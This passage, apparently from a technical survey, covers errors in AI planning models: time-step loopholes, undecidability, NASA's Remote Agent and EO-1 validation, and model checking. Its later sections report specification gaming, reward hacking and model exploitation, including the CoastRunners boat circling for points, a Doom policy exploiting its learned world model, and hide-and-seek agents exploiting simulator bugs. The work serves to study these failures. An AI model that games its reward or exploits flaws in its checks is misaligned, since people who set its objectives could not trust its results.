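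On 80 test problems, a PDDL+ planner given the translated versions solved 67, while the best of six planners designed for timed problems solved 59. The translation never produces an invalid plan, but it can lose valid ones if δ is too large. For example, a plan with actions at times 1/2 and 1/3 needs δ to be 1/6 or 1/6 divided by a whole number.

Discrete time limits how many steps fit into an hour, but it doesn't prevent loops within a single step. The original service fee still repeats forever, because a planner must apply events until none is applicable before moving to the next step.

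Nor does discrete time correct the charging action. It only sets a ceiling on the energy, and the ceiling depends on δ. If interfering actions must occur in separate steps, the most energy a plan can collect in one hour is as follows:

| Length of a step in hours | Sessions | Energy with the fixed gain | Energy with the proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 500 | 10 |
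| 0.001 | 500 | 5,000 | 10 |

A modeler who uses only the coarsest step might think 50 units is a plausible result. Running the planner again with a shorter step is an easy test. A result that keeps growing as the steps shrink suggests a loophole, whereas the corrected action gives the same result at every step length.

Large steps also distort continuous change. If heights and speeds are updated once every half second, the ball from the example first bounces at 1.5 seconds instead of 1, when it is already 2.5 meters below the floor. At 3 seconds, when it should have come to rest, it is 1.25 meters in the air. A large step can also miss a brief violation. In one of Fox and Long's plans for the lander, the battery reaches its lowest level 2.95 hours after dawn, when no activity starts or ends. A planner that checked the level only at the start and end of each activity would miss a dip below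 the safe minimum in between.

For the water tanks, using time steps can make the model more realistic. If the pipe can switch only once per step, and a step lasts about as long as the real pipe takes to move, the shortage after time 20 also appears in the model.

### What undecidability means for finding loopholes

Someone checking a model would like a program that finds every loophole of this kind or proves that none exists. In 2002, Helmert proved that no program can decide, for every planning problem with numbers, whether it has a plan. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) summarizes the proof, which also imitates a register machine. Each register becomes a number, and facts record which instruction comes next. The actions only add constants and compare numbers with zero, so the result holds even without durations or events.

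Planning is decidable with one numeric variable, and Helal and Lakemeyer proved that it remains so with two if the model has no facts. With two numeric variables and a single fact, it is already undecidable, and *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* notes that this holds even if no condition involves more than one variable.

No program can always determine whether a plan can use a loophole. Any numeric planning problem can be given an extra action that can be applied only once the goal is met and that fills the battery without using any resource. A plan can use this loophole exactly when the original problem has a plan. A program that always determined whether a loophole was usable would therefore also decide whether any numeric planning problem has a plan, which is impossible.

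This limits proofs that a model has no loopholes more than it limits searches for them. In a numeric model without durations or events, a program that tries all action sequences in order of length will eventually find a usable loophole if one exists. If none exists, the search may never end, and the harmless sequences checked so far don't prove that the next one is harmless.

A modeler can avoid the problem by restricting the values that quantities can take. If the battery level must be a whole number from 0 to 100, and the other quantities have similar limits, the model has finitely many states and a program can examine them all. Restrictions that keep continuous change decidable can be severe. In one class that Fox and Long describe, an action that changes the rate at which a quantity rises must also reset the quantity, so opening a second tap would set the water level in a tank back to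 zero.

A program can still search the text of any model for actions that have no minimum duration but a fixed gain, and for events that leave their own preconditions true. This simple check would flag the charging action and the service fee, along with some harmless entries. Vašíček and colleagues built a more thorough check into their reasoning program, which stops with a warning if it has to consider the same event at earlier and earlier times with no minimum delay in between. It detects the blinking light, but it also warns about a light that brightens once and then stops, where only finitely many events occur. It does not detect Zeno behavior in which the delays keep shrinking, like those between the ball's impacts.

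## How often model errors occur and how they are found

In May 1999, a program called the Remote Agent controlled parts of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft in a flight experiment. It consisted of a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a system that diagnosed faults. The planner's model was richer than a classical one because it included activities that took time, ran in parallel and shared a limited power supply. People had written the model by hand, as in classical planning.

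*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists 580 problem reports from April 1997 to April 1999. Of these, 233 concerned the planner, 100 the executive, 85 the diagnosis system and 162 everything else. About 45 percent of the planner reports, or roughly 105, concerned the planner's model, and less than 10 percent concerned its engine, the general-purpose search program. The rest involved matters such as the format of files that the components exchanged.

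The 45 percent is a share of reports, which could include requests for changes or reminders to check something, so it is not the share of errors that would have led to an unintended plan. Bernard and colleagues also write that for about a year and a half, the team changed the planner's model only to make the search more efficient, not because it had learned anything new about the spacecraft. The team also designed its tests mainly to exercise the models, which made model errors more likely to turn up than engine errors.

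Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) had a similar impression. They write in the preface to *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* that experience has shown most errors to be in domain models, but they give no figures. This is plausible because developers reuse a planning engine across many applications but write a new model for each one.

### Checking plans against separate requirements

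Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, describe how they tested a planner for incorrect plans and for failure to find a plan within its time limit. Every six to eight weeks they received a new version of the software and ran just under 300 test cases. Each case set 20 inputs, such as the start time, the state of the camera and the duration of turns. One group of cases covered every pair of the chosen input values at least once. Each case in another group changed a single value in a baseline problem the planner could already solve, so a failure pointed to that value.

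Detecting that the planner had produced no plan was trivial. To detect an incorrect plan, the testers needed something to compare it with, and they saw little point in validating the model against itself. The planning team therefore wrote a small set of requirements in predicate logic, and spacecraft engineers reviewed an English translation. A program called a test oracle then checked whether each plan met the requirements.

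The oracle also checked each plan against the planner's own model, which it translated into the same logic. A typical constraint in the model was that if a plan contains activity A, it must also contain activity B at a certain time relative to A. For example, while the camera takes pictures of an asteroid, the spacecraft must point the camera at it. Using both checks helps to locate a fault:

| Does the plan obey the model? | Does it meet the requirements? | Where the fault probably lies |
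|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | In the engine |
| Yes | No | In the model, or in the requirements |
| Yes | Yes | No fault found |

A plan in the last row can still be wrong, because the requirements may be incomplete or their English translation may be inaccurate. Smith and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

They sorted the defects they found into four types. The "other ways" in this table include 22 tests of the planner's interfaces and chance discoveries during development:

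| Type of defect | Found by the two groups of test cases | Found in other ways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Incorrect plan | 42 | 9 | 51 |
| Interface | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| Engine | 27 | 30 | 57 |
| All types | 129 | 64 | 193 |

Of the 84 defects in the first two rows, 33 resulted in no plan rather than a wrong one. The two groups of test cases found 88 percent of these 84 defects but only half of the interface and engine defects.

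Engine defects make up 30 percent of this table, but less than 10 percent (at most 23) of the planner's 233 problem reports in the report by Bernard and colleagues. The two publications must have counted or classified the defects differently, even though Smith and Muscettola worked on both. The share of errors attributed to the model therefore depends considerably on who classifies them.

Incorrect plans were easier to diagnose than missing ones. Testers took two or three days per round of tests to review the incorrect plans, because the oracle identified which parts of each plan broke a requirement. Missing plans took eight to ten days per round, because the testers had to read a record of the search and work out where it had gone wrong.

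The testers' time, rather than computing time, limited the number of tests. A round took 5.6 work-weeks, of which running the tests took 0.1. The testers spent three weeks updating and debugging the test cases and tools, largely because the model and the input formats kept changing.

### What the tests missed

Many new planner problems emerged in the last four months before the flight, after formal testing had ended. According to Bernard and colleagues, the planner was working correctly in the vast majority of these cases but could not find a plan in time. One cause was a mistaken assumption in the tests that the spacecraft never needed more than 20 minutes to turn, when some real turns took over an hour.

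Another cause was a late schedule change. The team had tested a six-day scenario, but the flight would last only two days, which removed the slack between activities. One problem arose only for certain combinations of three quantities: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next period for navigation pictures, and the duration of a turn. Tests that cover every pair of values can miss such a combination.

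In the final scenario, a fault could interrupt the plan at any time, so the team had to know whether the planner could always make a new one. There were 172,800 possible start times, one for each second of the two days. The team worked out by hand 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and tested 88 start times at, near and between them. The tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of all start times. The team prepared emergency procedures for those cases.

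The team left some known problems in place. Any change to the software required new tests, so a review board became less willing to approve changes as the flight approached. It rejected 18 of 66 requests. In some cases the team left a model unchanged and introduced operating rules to avoid the situation in which it would fail, which makes the error harmless as long as the operators follow the rules.

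The Remote Agent's planner showed no faults during the flight. On the first day its search took more steps than in a ground test the day before, but only because the spacecraft had a different file of asteroids to photograph. The next morning, the Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine, which stopped the experiment. The cause was a bug in the executive, not a modeling error. Two processes each waited for the other, which had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground.

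### Why a model cannot reveal its own errors

Suppose a model's load action puts no limit on how many packages a truck can hold. The model is correct if the truck is large but wrong if it holds only one package. The model's text is the same in both cases, so a program that reads only the text cannot determine whether the model is correct. Finding the error requires another source of information about what the model should be, such as a set of requirements, the result of executing a plan, a reference model or a person who knows the domain.

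Some errors, such as an action that uses an undeclared predicate, can be found from the model alone because they are wrong whatever the modeler intended. Sleath and Bercher (2023), in *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes*, compiled a list of errors that parsers and modeling tools could detect, and tested well-known planners and editors on models containing them. They describe modeling software as sparse and mostly limited to superficial help, such as syntax highlighting. Better tools would save modelers time, but a parser cannot infer from the grammar of PDDL that an arm should pick up only clear blocks.

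The names in a planning model are a partial exception. They helped language models repair damaged planning models, as described in the second section. The second source here is the reader's general knowledge.

A written description can also expose an error. The 2005 workshop volume includes a paper by Henning Dierks, *Finding Optimal Plans for Domains with Restricted Continuous Effects with UPPAAL CORA*, with a model for landing airplanes. Each plane has an earliest, a target and a latest landing time. Dierks writes that the action for a late landing starts at the target time and lasts at most until the latest time. The printed code sets a different limit:

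```
:duration (<= ?duration (- (latest ?p) (earliest ?p)))
```

The last term should be the target time, not the earliest time. Flight KL101 has an earliest time of 129, a target of 155 and a latest time of 559. The action starts at 155 and may last 559 − 129 = 430 time units, so the model allows the plane to land at 585, 26 units too late.

This is a permissive error, but it does not affect the plan in the paper. Landing late adds 10 to the cost per time unit, so a planner that minimizes cost does not delay the landing, and the plane lands at 178. The error would matter if the runway stayed busy until after 559. No valid plan would then exist, but the planner could return a plan that lands the plane too late.

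When two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Here the name "latest" is enough to tell, but in other cases someone has to ask an expert.

Two sources can also agree because they contain the same mistake. Suppose a modeler has a 10 percent chance of overlooking a condition, and so does the person who writes the requirements. If they work independently, both overlook it in 1 percent of cases. If the same person writes both texts, the condition can be missing from both in up to 10 percent of cases, because someone who didn't think of it while writing the model may not think of it while writing the requirements. The engineers' review was therefore important for the Remote Agent, since the planning team had written the requirements itself.

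### Checking the planner on Earth Observing One

NASA's satellite Earth Observing One, or EO-1, photographs the Earth's surface. A planner on board began to command its observations in January 2004. Cichy, Chien and colleagues describe how they checked its model in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, another paper in the 2005 workshop volume. They used several second sources:

| Second source | How the team used it |
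|---|---|
| Operating documents | It copied existing limits into the model, such as a maximum of 19 minutes for keeping one instrument on |
| Engineers and operators | They reviewed the model for wrong values and assumptions, drawing on three years of flying the satellite |
| Specialists for each subsystem | They listed ways in which the software could damage the satellite, and the team added safeguards |
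| Earlier command sequences | The team gave the planner old requests and compared its commands with those the ground staff had sent |
| Data from the satellite | The team compared the recorded effects of commands with the effects its software predicted |

The comparison with earlier commands could reveal a precondition that nobody had thought to write down. If the planner put two commands in a different order from the ground staff, the staff might have been following a rule that the model lacked. Some differences could also be harmless, so someone had to examine each one. This method covers only the kinds of request that the ground staff had already handled.

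The team then tested the software in simulation. Even with two values per input, there were 2³⁶ combinations, or over 68 billion, and each test took a few hours on average. The team therefore varied the inputs at random around a typical mission. In six months, it simulated more than six years of operations.

During these tests, a simulator compared the software's activities with the timing, state and resource limits in the planner's own model. This comparison could show that the software had broken a rule in the model, but not that the model lacked a rule. The team therefore built a safety monitor, whose developers had no knowledge of the models, to check the software's commands to the satellite against safety and operating rules. But these rules came from the same reviews that had shaped the models, so a danger that the reviewers overlooked could be missing from both. On the most realistic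 test computers, the team used another simulator, which had separate developers and covered parts of the satellite that the planner's model left out.

Before each activity, the executive on EO-1 tested whether the activity's conditions held. The team generated some of these tests automatically from the planner's model, so those tests were not independent of it. This kept the executive and the planner consistent, and the tests could catch an unexpected change in the satellite's state. But if the model contained a wrong condition, the generated test would contain it too.

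The paper's example of a generated test, which concerns calibrating an instrument, shows how this could happen. According to the text and the code comments, the instrument's cover must be open, but the code requires the value "closed" in both the planner's model and the generated test. This may be a slip in the printed example or a quirk in how the software names the cover's states. If it were a real error, the generated test would repeat it instead of catching it.

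### Searching a model for bad plans

Testers can read only perhaps 100 plans by hand. A model checker can explore billions of states, but someone has to specify what it should check. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues describe a program they wrote to translate models from the EO-1 planner's language into the language of the model checker Spin.

They demonstrate it on a small invented model of a planetary rover. The rover should drill, store the results in a buffer and send them to a spacecraft. The rover's battery starts at 75 units and may not fall below 10. Drilling uses 70 units, sending uses 30, and charging adds 25.

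Havelund and colleagues used Spin to search for any sequence in which the rover finishes sending. In the sequence it returned, the rover sent its data before it had drilled, which was possible because the send action did not check whether the buffer contained anything. Spin could not detect the mistake, since the sequence satisfied the search condition. The researchers noticed it because they knew the purpose of the experiment.

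The researchers added the precondition that the buffer be full and an effect that empties it. Spin then found no sequence, because the three activities would leave the battery at 75 + 25 − 70 − 30 = 0 units, below the minimum. After the researchers raised the starting level to 85 and the battery's capacity to 110, Spin returned the intended sequence of drilling, charging and sending.

Correcting an error that rules out good plans can make bad plans possible, so modelers should repeat earlier checks after such a correction. In the original model, the rover could never complete all three activities, so the bad sequence could not become a complete plan. If the researchers had corrected only the battery, the rover could have sent an empty buffer, charged and then drilled, finishing with exactly 10 units and the results still on board. The battery error had hidden the effect of the missing precondition.

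Havelund and colleagues then checked the real EO-1 model, which had well over 100 activities and about 7,300 lines. Its designers worried that one activity might read from the satellite's data recorder while another was writing to it. Spin found no such case in a search of 2.5 billion states, which took 2.6 days on one processor and 8 hours on eight. This is good evidence for one property, but not a proof, because the search did not cover every state and the translation left out durations and real numbers.

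An earlier study, *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (Smith, Holzmann and colleagues, 2005), did find an undesirable plan. It used Spin to check whether a planner's model guaranteed certain desirable properties. According to Shrinah and Eder, one requirement was that every plan include five activities that produce data. The buffer could hold four blocks of data, and two other activities could free space in it. Spin found a sequence that used both at the start, when the buffer was empty, so the buffer filled after four data-producing activities and had no room for the fifth.

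Shrinah and Eder object that no sound planner would return this sequence, because the goal was to schedule all five activities. They are right if the goal is mandatory, but spacecraft planners may be allowed to drop goals. The Remote Agent's planner, for example, could reject low-priority goals it could not achieve, such as taking pictures of asteroids when there was not enough time. A planner with that freedom might return the wasteful sequence if its search did not find a better order. Whether the sequence is a possible plan therefore depends on how the planner treats its goals, which may not be clear from the domain model alone.

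### Measuring errors in models that programs write

Language models can now write and repair planning models, but counting how often a planner then finds a plan can greatly overstate their success. Suppose a program writes the truck model from the section on delete effects but omits the effect that removes the truck from its old location when it drives. On ten test problems with one to ten packages, an optimal planner finds a plan every time. Only the plan for a single package is valid in the intended model, so just 10 percent of the plans are correct.

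A reference model makes it possible to calculate the second rate, but plans need to be checked in both directions. Running the planner on the new model and validating its plans against the reference model can reveal permissive errors that affect those plans. This test misses restrictive errors that rule out other good plans. Finding those requires also running the planner on the reference model and validating its plans against the new one. An error can still go undetected if none of the test problems depends on it.

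Comparing the text of two models gives another measure, but a single missing line may barely affect it and still change the result for most of the plans. In the repair experiments by Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, the best language model's repairs were close to the original text on average, but in one domain they satisfied very few of the example plans.

Those experiments measure how well a language model can restore a damaged copy of a familiar text, but not how many errors it makes when it writes a planning model for a new domain. A new domain usually has no reference model, and having the same language model write the test cases may not help, because it can omit the same condition from both the planning model and the tests.

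## Plans that fail and plans that succeed in the wrong way

An unintended plan can fail, or it can reach its goal in a way the user doesn't want. A plan for a robot arm to take a block from under a tower fails because the model misdescribes what the arm can do. A plan to send ten parcels by courier for 200 euros delivers every parcel, but the company would have rejected it because its own driver would cost only 40. Research on machine learning has separate names for these outcomes, and its best-known examples resemble the parcel plan.

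### Specification gaming and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a number called the reward. The rule it learns for picking an action in each situation is called a policy. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy for the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but they used the game's score as the reward, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. The boat learned to circle in a lagoon and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

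*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) includes this case in a collection of about 60. It defines specification gaming as behavior that meets the literal specification of an objective but misses the intended outcome. In another case from the collection, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. When the specification is a reward, the usual term is "reward hacking", and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the two terms as synonyms.

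Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" to cover the environment in which a program trains as well as the reward, so they count exploiting a simulator bug as gaming. In that sense, a planner's whole domain model is a specification, and pulling out the bottom block is gaming too. This usage is consistent, but it gives the same name to the tower and the parcels, which need different repairs. In a stricter sense, specification gaming covers only cases in which the actions work as expected and the outcome is still unwanted, as with the boat, which did score its points.

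### Wrong predictions and wrong aims

A domain model has a predictive part, which describes the initial state and what each action requires and changes. Its aims are the goal, the costs and any constraints on what a plan may do. A prediction error is a mistake in the predictive part, and a specification error is a mistake in the aims.

To find out whether an unintended plan comes from wrong predictions or wrong aims, a modeler can correct the predictive part of the model, leave the aims alone and run the planner again. If the plan is no longer valid, a prediction error caused it. If the planner still returns it, the aims are wrong. The corrections have to be true. Adding a precondition that no courier ever meets could also block the courier plan, but it would make the predictions worse.

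| Error in the model | Unintended plan | What happens in the world | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | The arm picks up the bottom block | The tower falls | Prediction |
| Type too broad | A truck is loaded into itself | Nobody can do it | Prediction |
| Missing delete effect | A truck loads at a depot it has left | There is no truck to load | Prediction |
| Fuel tested but not reserved | Two burners use the same 10 liters | A burner runs out of fuel | Prediction |
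| Fixed gain for any charging time | A rover charges for seconds | The battery gains almost nothing | Prediction |
| Incomplete goal | A diver photographs a cave with two tanks | The diver gets the picture and is stranded | Specification |
| Penalty too low | The driver delivers nothing | The parcels stay where they are | Specification |
| Damage without a penalty | The robot pushes a box over a rug | The box arrives and the rug is dirty | Specification |
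| Courier's price left out | Couriers take ten parcels | The parcels arrive, for 200 euros | Specification |

The last entry is the least clear specification error, because a price is a fact about the world and the model wrongly predicts a bill of 0 euros. But the plan still reaches its goal by the predicted steps, so during execution the error looks like the other specification errors. A penalty for dirtying the rug is a clearer example of a specification error, since it represents only how much someone minds a dirty rug.

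Restrictive errors in preconditions and effects are prediction errors too, but they cause no failed plans of their own.

Monitoring a plan while a machine carries it out can reveal a prediction error that the plan depends on, because the error eventually makes an action impossible or leaves the world in an unexpected state. A specification error may go unnoticed, since the actions can all work and reach the goal exactly as planned. Tests like those that the satellite EO-1 ran before each activity could stop the truck plan when no truck is at the depot, but they would not stop the diver from swimming in.

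*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes a related distinction between specification problems and robustness problems. Each of its test environments has a performance function that is hidden from the learning program. The problem is one of specification if the visible reward differs from this function, and one of robustness if the two agree but the program may still fail to achieve its goal safely.

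### Failed plans that do damage, and harm to bystanders

When the arm pulls out the bottom block, the blocks above it may break. Under the test, this is a missing precondition, even though the damage makes it look like a side effect, because restoring the precondition "clear" removes the plan regardless of how the goals treat broken blocks. The amount of damage affects how urgent the repair is but doesn't change which part of the model needs it.

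Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, mention a much graver case, in which a robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped under it and drove on, dragging the person along. They present it as a system acting on incorrect predictions. This assumes that the car would have stopped if its model had included the person. A better model would not have helped if the car's objective gave no weight to someone in that position.

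An omitted effect that matters only to bystanders is harder to classify. Suppose the model of the oil-leaking truck, from the section on side effects, has no fact for oil. The model wrongly implies that the road stays clean, but the truck still reaches the factory as planned, and only the animals suffer. As with the rug, adding the missing fact alone would not change the plan, so this case counts as a specification error.

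The type of an omission depends on the goals and constraints in the rest of the model. If the author has already protected the road, for instance with one of Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints, then the aims are right, and the planner violates them only because the model leaves out the oil.

### Model exploitation

Prediction errors have a close counterpart in model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns a predictive model of its environment, often called a world model, from data and uses the predictions to train a policy or choose actions. Model exploitation means choosing actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

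*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, with a subscript for whatever determines it. If T is the true transition model, which gives the results of actions, and T′ is the learned one, the pair is exploitable when two policies π and π′ exist such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In reality π is better, but the learned model ranks π′ higher. The definition follows the treatment of reward hacking in *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, where the transition model stays the same and an intended reward R disagrees with a written reward R′:

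J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π)

Every reversal that a wrong model produces could also come from some wrong reward in the true environment, but some reversals produced by a wrong reward could not come from a wrong model. For example, if the intended reward is for pressing button A and the written one is for pressing button B, no mistake about what the buttons do could cause the same reversal, because the reward depends only on which button is pressed. More accurate predictions therefore cannot correct every specification error.

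The main theorem concerns policies that can mix actions in continuously varying proportions. If a learned model ranks these policies differently from reality, and does not rate them all equal, it rates the worse policy higher in at least one pair. Training may still end with the right policy, and the two policies in the reversed pair may be almost equally good.

A second result limits the size of the reversal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, H is the effective horizon (roughly the number of future steps that count), and δ is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state. When the two rankings disagree, their margins cannot both exceed δH². If δ is 0.001 and H is 10, this limit is 0.1, or 1 percent of the highest possible total reward. If H is 100, the limit is 10, or 10 percent.

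This helps little in classical planning. A classical action has one definite result, and δ measures the worst error anywhere, so one wrong result in one state makes δ equal to 1. The paper's exact limit then allows margins of up to H − 1, when the highest possible total is H.

### A policy that learned to play the model

The standard experiment on model exploitation, from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

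Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They used these games to train one neural network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next compressed picture and whether the player dies. They then trained a small policy entirely inside this learned game and tested it in the real one.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's early attempts, the policy found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form, the player moved in a way that made it vanish. This is impossible in the real game. They explain that such a policy usually reaches situations unlike the training data, where the predictions are wrong. Their policy could also read the predicting network's internal state, which made it easier to find movements that influenced the predictions.

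As a remedy, they made the predictions more random. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance enters each prediction:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policy survived almost the whole learned game but did no better in the real game than random play, which scores 210. At 0.10 it did not need a trick, because the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the player did. Higher temperatures add randomness, which makes a trick less reliable, so training favors policies that dodge. At 1.15 the learned game was harder than the real one, and at 1.30 it was too hard for the policy to learn as much.

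The score in the learned game fell with every increase in temperature, while the score in the real game rose until the temperature reached 1.15. Choosing the temperature by the learned game's score would have selected the worst policy in the table, so only tests in the real game could identify the right setting.

### Ensembles and short predictions

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera et al., 2018) reports the same problem in simulated walking and swimming robots. It also explains why the usual precaution, testing the model on held-out data, is not enough. Held-out data come from the same situations as the training data, but policy training moves toward situations where data are scarce and the model's errors make the policy look better than it is.

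Their solution was to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data but with different starting weights and a different order of examples. At each imagined step, a randomly chosen network predicts the next state, so a policy cannot exploit one network's mistake for long. The program regularly checks how many networks predict that the policy has improved. If fewer than 70 percent do, it soon stops training the policy and collects new data from the real environment. Kurutach and colleagues report that this matched leading methods that use no predictive model, with about a hundredth of the data.

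An ensemble helps where its members disagree. But networks that learn from the same data can share a mistake, just as a planning model and the requirements its author writes can omit the same thing.

Shorter predictions also help, as the formula δH² suggests. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) reports that an ensemble with short imagined runs was enough to prevent model exploitation. The method in *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step. On one simulated task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, its predicted and actual rewards differed little. A classical planner can't shorten its predictions as much, because a valid plan has to reach the goal.

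### Robots that practice in generated video

Many recent world models generate video of what a robot's cameras would show after each action. These models tend to overestimate how well the robot's actions will work. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *PlayWorld* that the most common error of models trained on data from human operators was to show a success where the real attempt had failed. Human demonstrations are mostly successes, so the training data contains few missed grasps.

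*DreamTrue* (2026) measured this bias by comparing predicted success rates with those in a conventional simulator. The baseline predictions followed the line y = 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the correct rate. On that line, a policy that always fails gets a predicted success rate of 8.7 percent, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time gets 91.4 percent. The error therefore inflates the predicted rates of the worst policies most. An improved world model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

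A policy trained inside an overly optimistic model can learn to exploit the model's errors. When Yin and colleagues trained policies inside the model that had learned from demonstrations, training became unstable as the policies took advantage of failures the model did not recognize, and real success rates fell. They then used 30 hours of data from a robot that played with objects on its own, including its slips and collisions. Training in the resulting model improved real success rates by up to 65 percent.

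*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) kept the imagined runs short by starting some of them near critical moments, such as states in which the policy had failed. It also updated the world model with new runs from the improved policy. On one robot arm, the average success rate over three real tasks rose from 51.1 to 80.0 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for an earlier method. On a less precise arm, it rose from 15.5 to 28.9 percent, compared with 18.9 percent. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead scores how unrealistic each part of an imagined run is and penalizes the worst parts.

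Training in a world model can work very well. In *World4RL* (2025), policies trained this way had an average success rate of 93.3 percent on six real tasks. The data for each task included 50 human demonstrations, 50 runs of an earlier policy, and 50 runs of random actions. However, every test of a task began from the same arrangement of objects, which is easier than a varied start.

People can also correct a world model directly. In the method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, people judge which of two imagined runs is more realistic, not which is more successful. In a maze, a route through a wall is shorter, so someone who judged success might prefer it and reinforce the error. With 1,600 such comparisons, the share of correct predictions in a 10 × 10 maze rose from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. Like negative plans in the repair of planning models, the comparisons indicate what should be impossible.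 The experiment measured prediction accuracy but did not test whether a policy could still exploit the remaining errors.

### Bugs in simulators

A policy can also train in a human-written simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek between two teams in a simulated room with boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to jump onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to remove a ramp by pushing it through a wall at just the right angle.

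These simulator exploits are a third case, distinct from prediction errors and specification errors, in which a policy succeeds in training but fails when transferred to the physical world. The seekers did not act on a false prediction, since surfing works in the simulator and earns real reward there. The reward was not at fault either, since seekers are supposed to find hiders. The fault lies in the simulator, which differs from the physical world it imitates. A physical robot running the seekers' policy would stand on its box without moving.

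The fireball policy also earned its points during training, so a simulator and a learned model are similar in this respect, but the researchers measured success in different places. Ha and Schmidhuber wanted a policy for the real game, so a high score in the learned one was worthless to them. The hide-and-seek researchers had no physical room to test their teams in. They wanted strategies a person might use, so surfing on boxes was unwanted even in the simulator.

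When a simulated game is the only world there is, even the difference between a wrong environment and a wrong reward is partly a matter of choice. In one of Dharna and colleagues' cases, researchers trained a team to fight battles in the game StarCraft II. The team learned to leave the area in which the training program controlled it, so that the game's built-in program took over and fought well. The researchers changed the boundary. If they had penalized leaving instead, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the case as a flaw in the reward. A change to a model of a physical truck can be judged a correction or not by the facts about the truck, but a game's designers can change the rules as they like.

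Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs matter outside simulators because they are examples of false assumptions the designer never thought about. The designer of a system for directing traffic, for example, could assume without realizing it that the routing software has no security holes.

When a validator is the only judge of the plans, as in a planning competition, the planning model serves as a simulator. If a competition model allowed an arm to pull a block from under a tower, a plan that did so would count as correct.

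## Exact planners compared with learned systems that game their specifications

The planner that hired ten couriers and the policy that drove a boat in circles went wrong in similar ways. Each found the best result its specification allowed, and each specification omitted something its author wanted. It is tempting to treat the planner as the simplest case of specification gaming and to argue as follows:

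1. The plan depends only on the model and the search.
2. The search is exact, meaning that it returns a lowest-cost valid plan.
3. The model departs from what its author intended.
4. Therefore the departure appears in the plan.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises, because an exact planner with a flawed model still returns the intended plan when that is the only optimal plan in the model. The argument becomes valid if the third premise is that every optimal plan in the model is unintended, because an exact planner must return one of those plans.

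### When the search is not exact

A plan depends only on the model and the search, which includes the time limit, the rule for breaking ties and sometimes the order of the actions in the file.

Some planners keep looking for shorter plans until their time runs out. Suppose such a planner works on the flawed truck model in which driving does not remove the truck from its old location. It has to deliver ten packages and first finds the 39-action plan that a real truck could carry out. In the flawed model, it can then leave out nine round trips to the depot, saving two actions each time, until the plan has only 21 actions. A real truck needs at least 39, so every shorter plan the planner finds with its extra time, including the first, would fail in practice.

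A short time limit is still a poor safeguard, because a hurried search may well find the 21-action plan first.

Ties weaken the argument in a different way. In the parcel model without a metric, all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to divide ten parcels between the driver and the courier are optimal. Only the intended division gives every parcel to the driver. The third premise is false here because that division is optimal, but a planner that chose a division at random would find it about once in a thousand runs.

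Human review comes after the search, so it can stop people from carrying out a bad plan but can't change which plan the planner returns. A dispatcher who reads the 21-action plan may notice that the truck loads a second package at a depot it has left. Other errors are harder to see. The airplane model described earlier allowed a plane to land 26 time units too late, and a reviewer would have to know the correct limit and check the arithmetic to notice.

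### What else shapes a trained system

A trained policy's behavior depends on its reward, but also on what it happened to try and which situations it encountered during training, and on how it generalizes to new situations.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that occurs. Suppose an exploit requires a sequence of moves that a policy makes by chance once in a million games. If training lasts 100,000 games, the exploit has about a 10 percent chance of occurring. An exact planner with the same specification and a correct model of the game would return the exploit on its first run.

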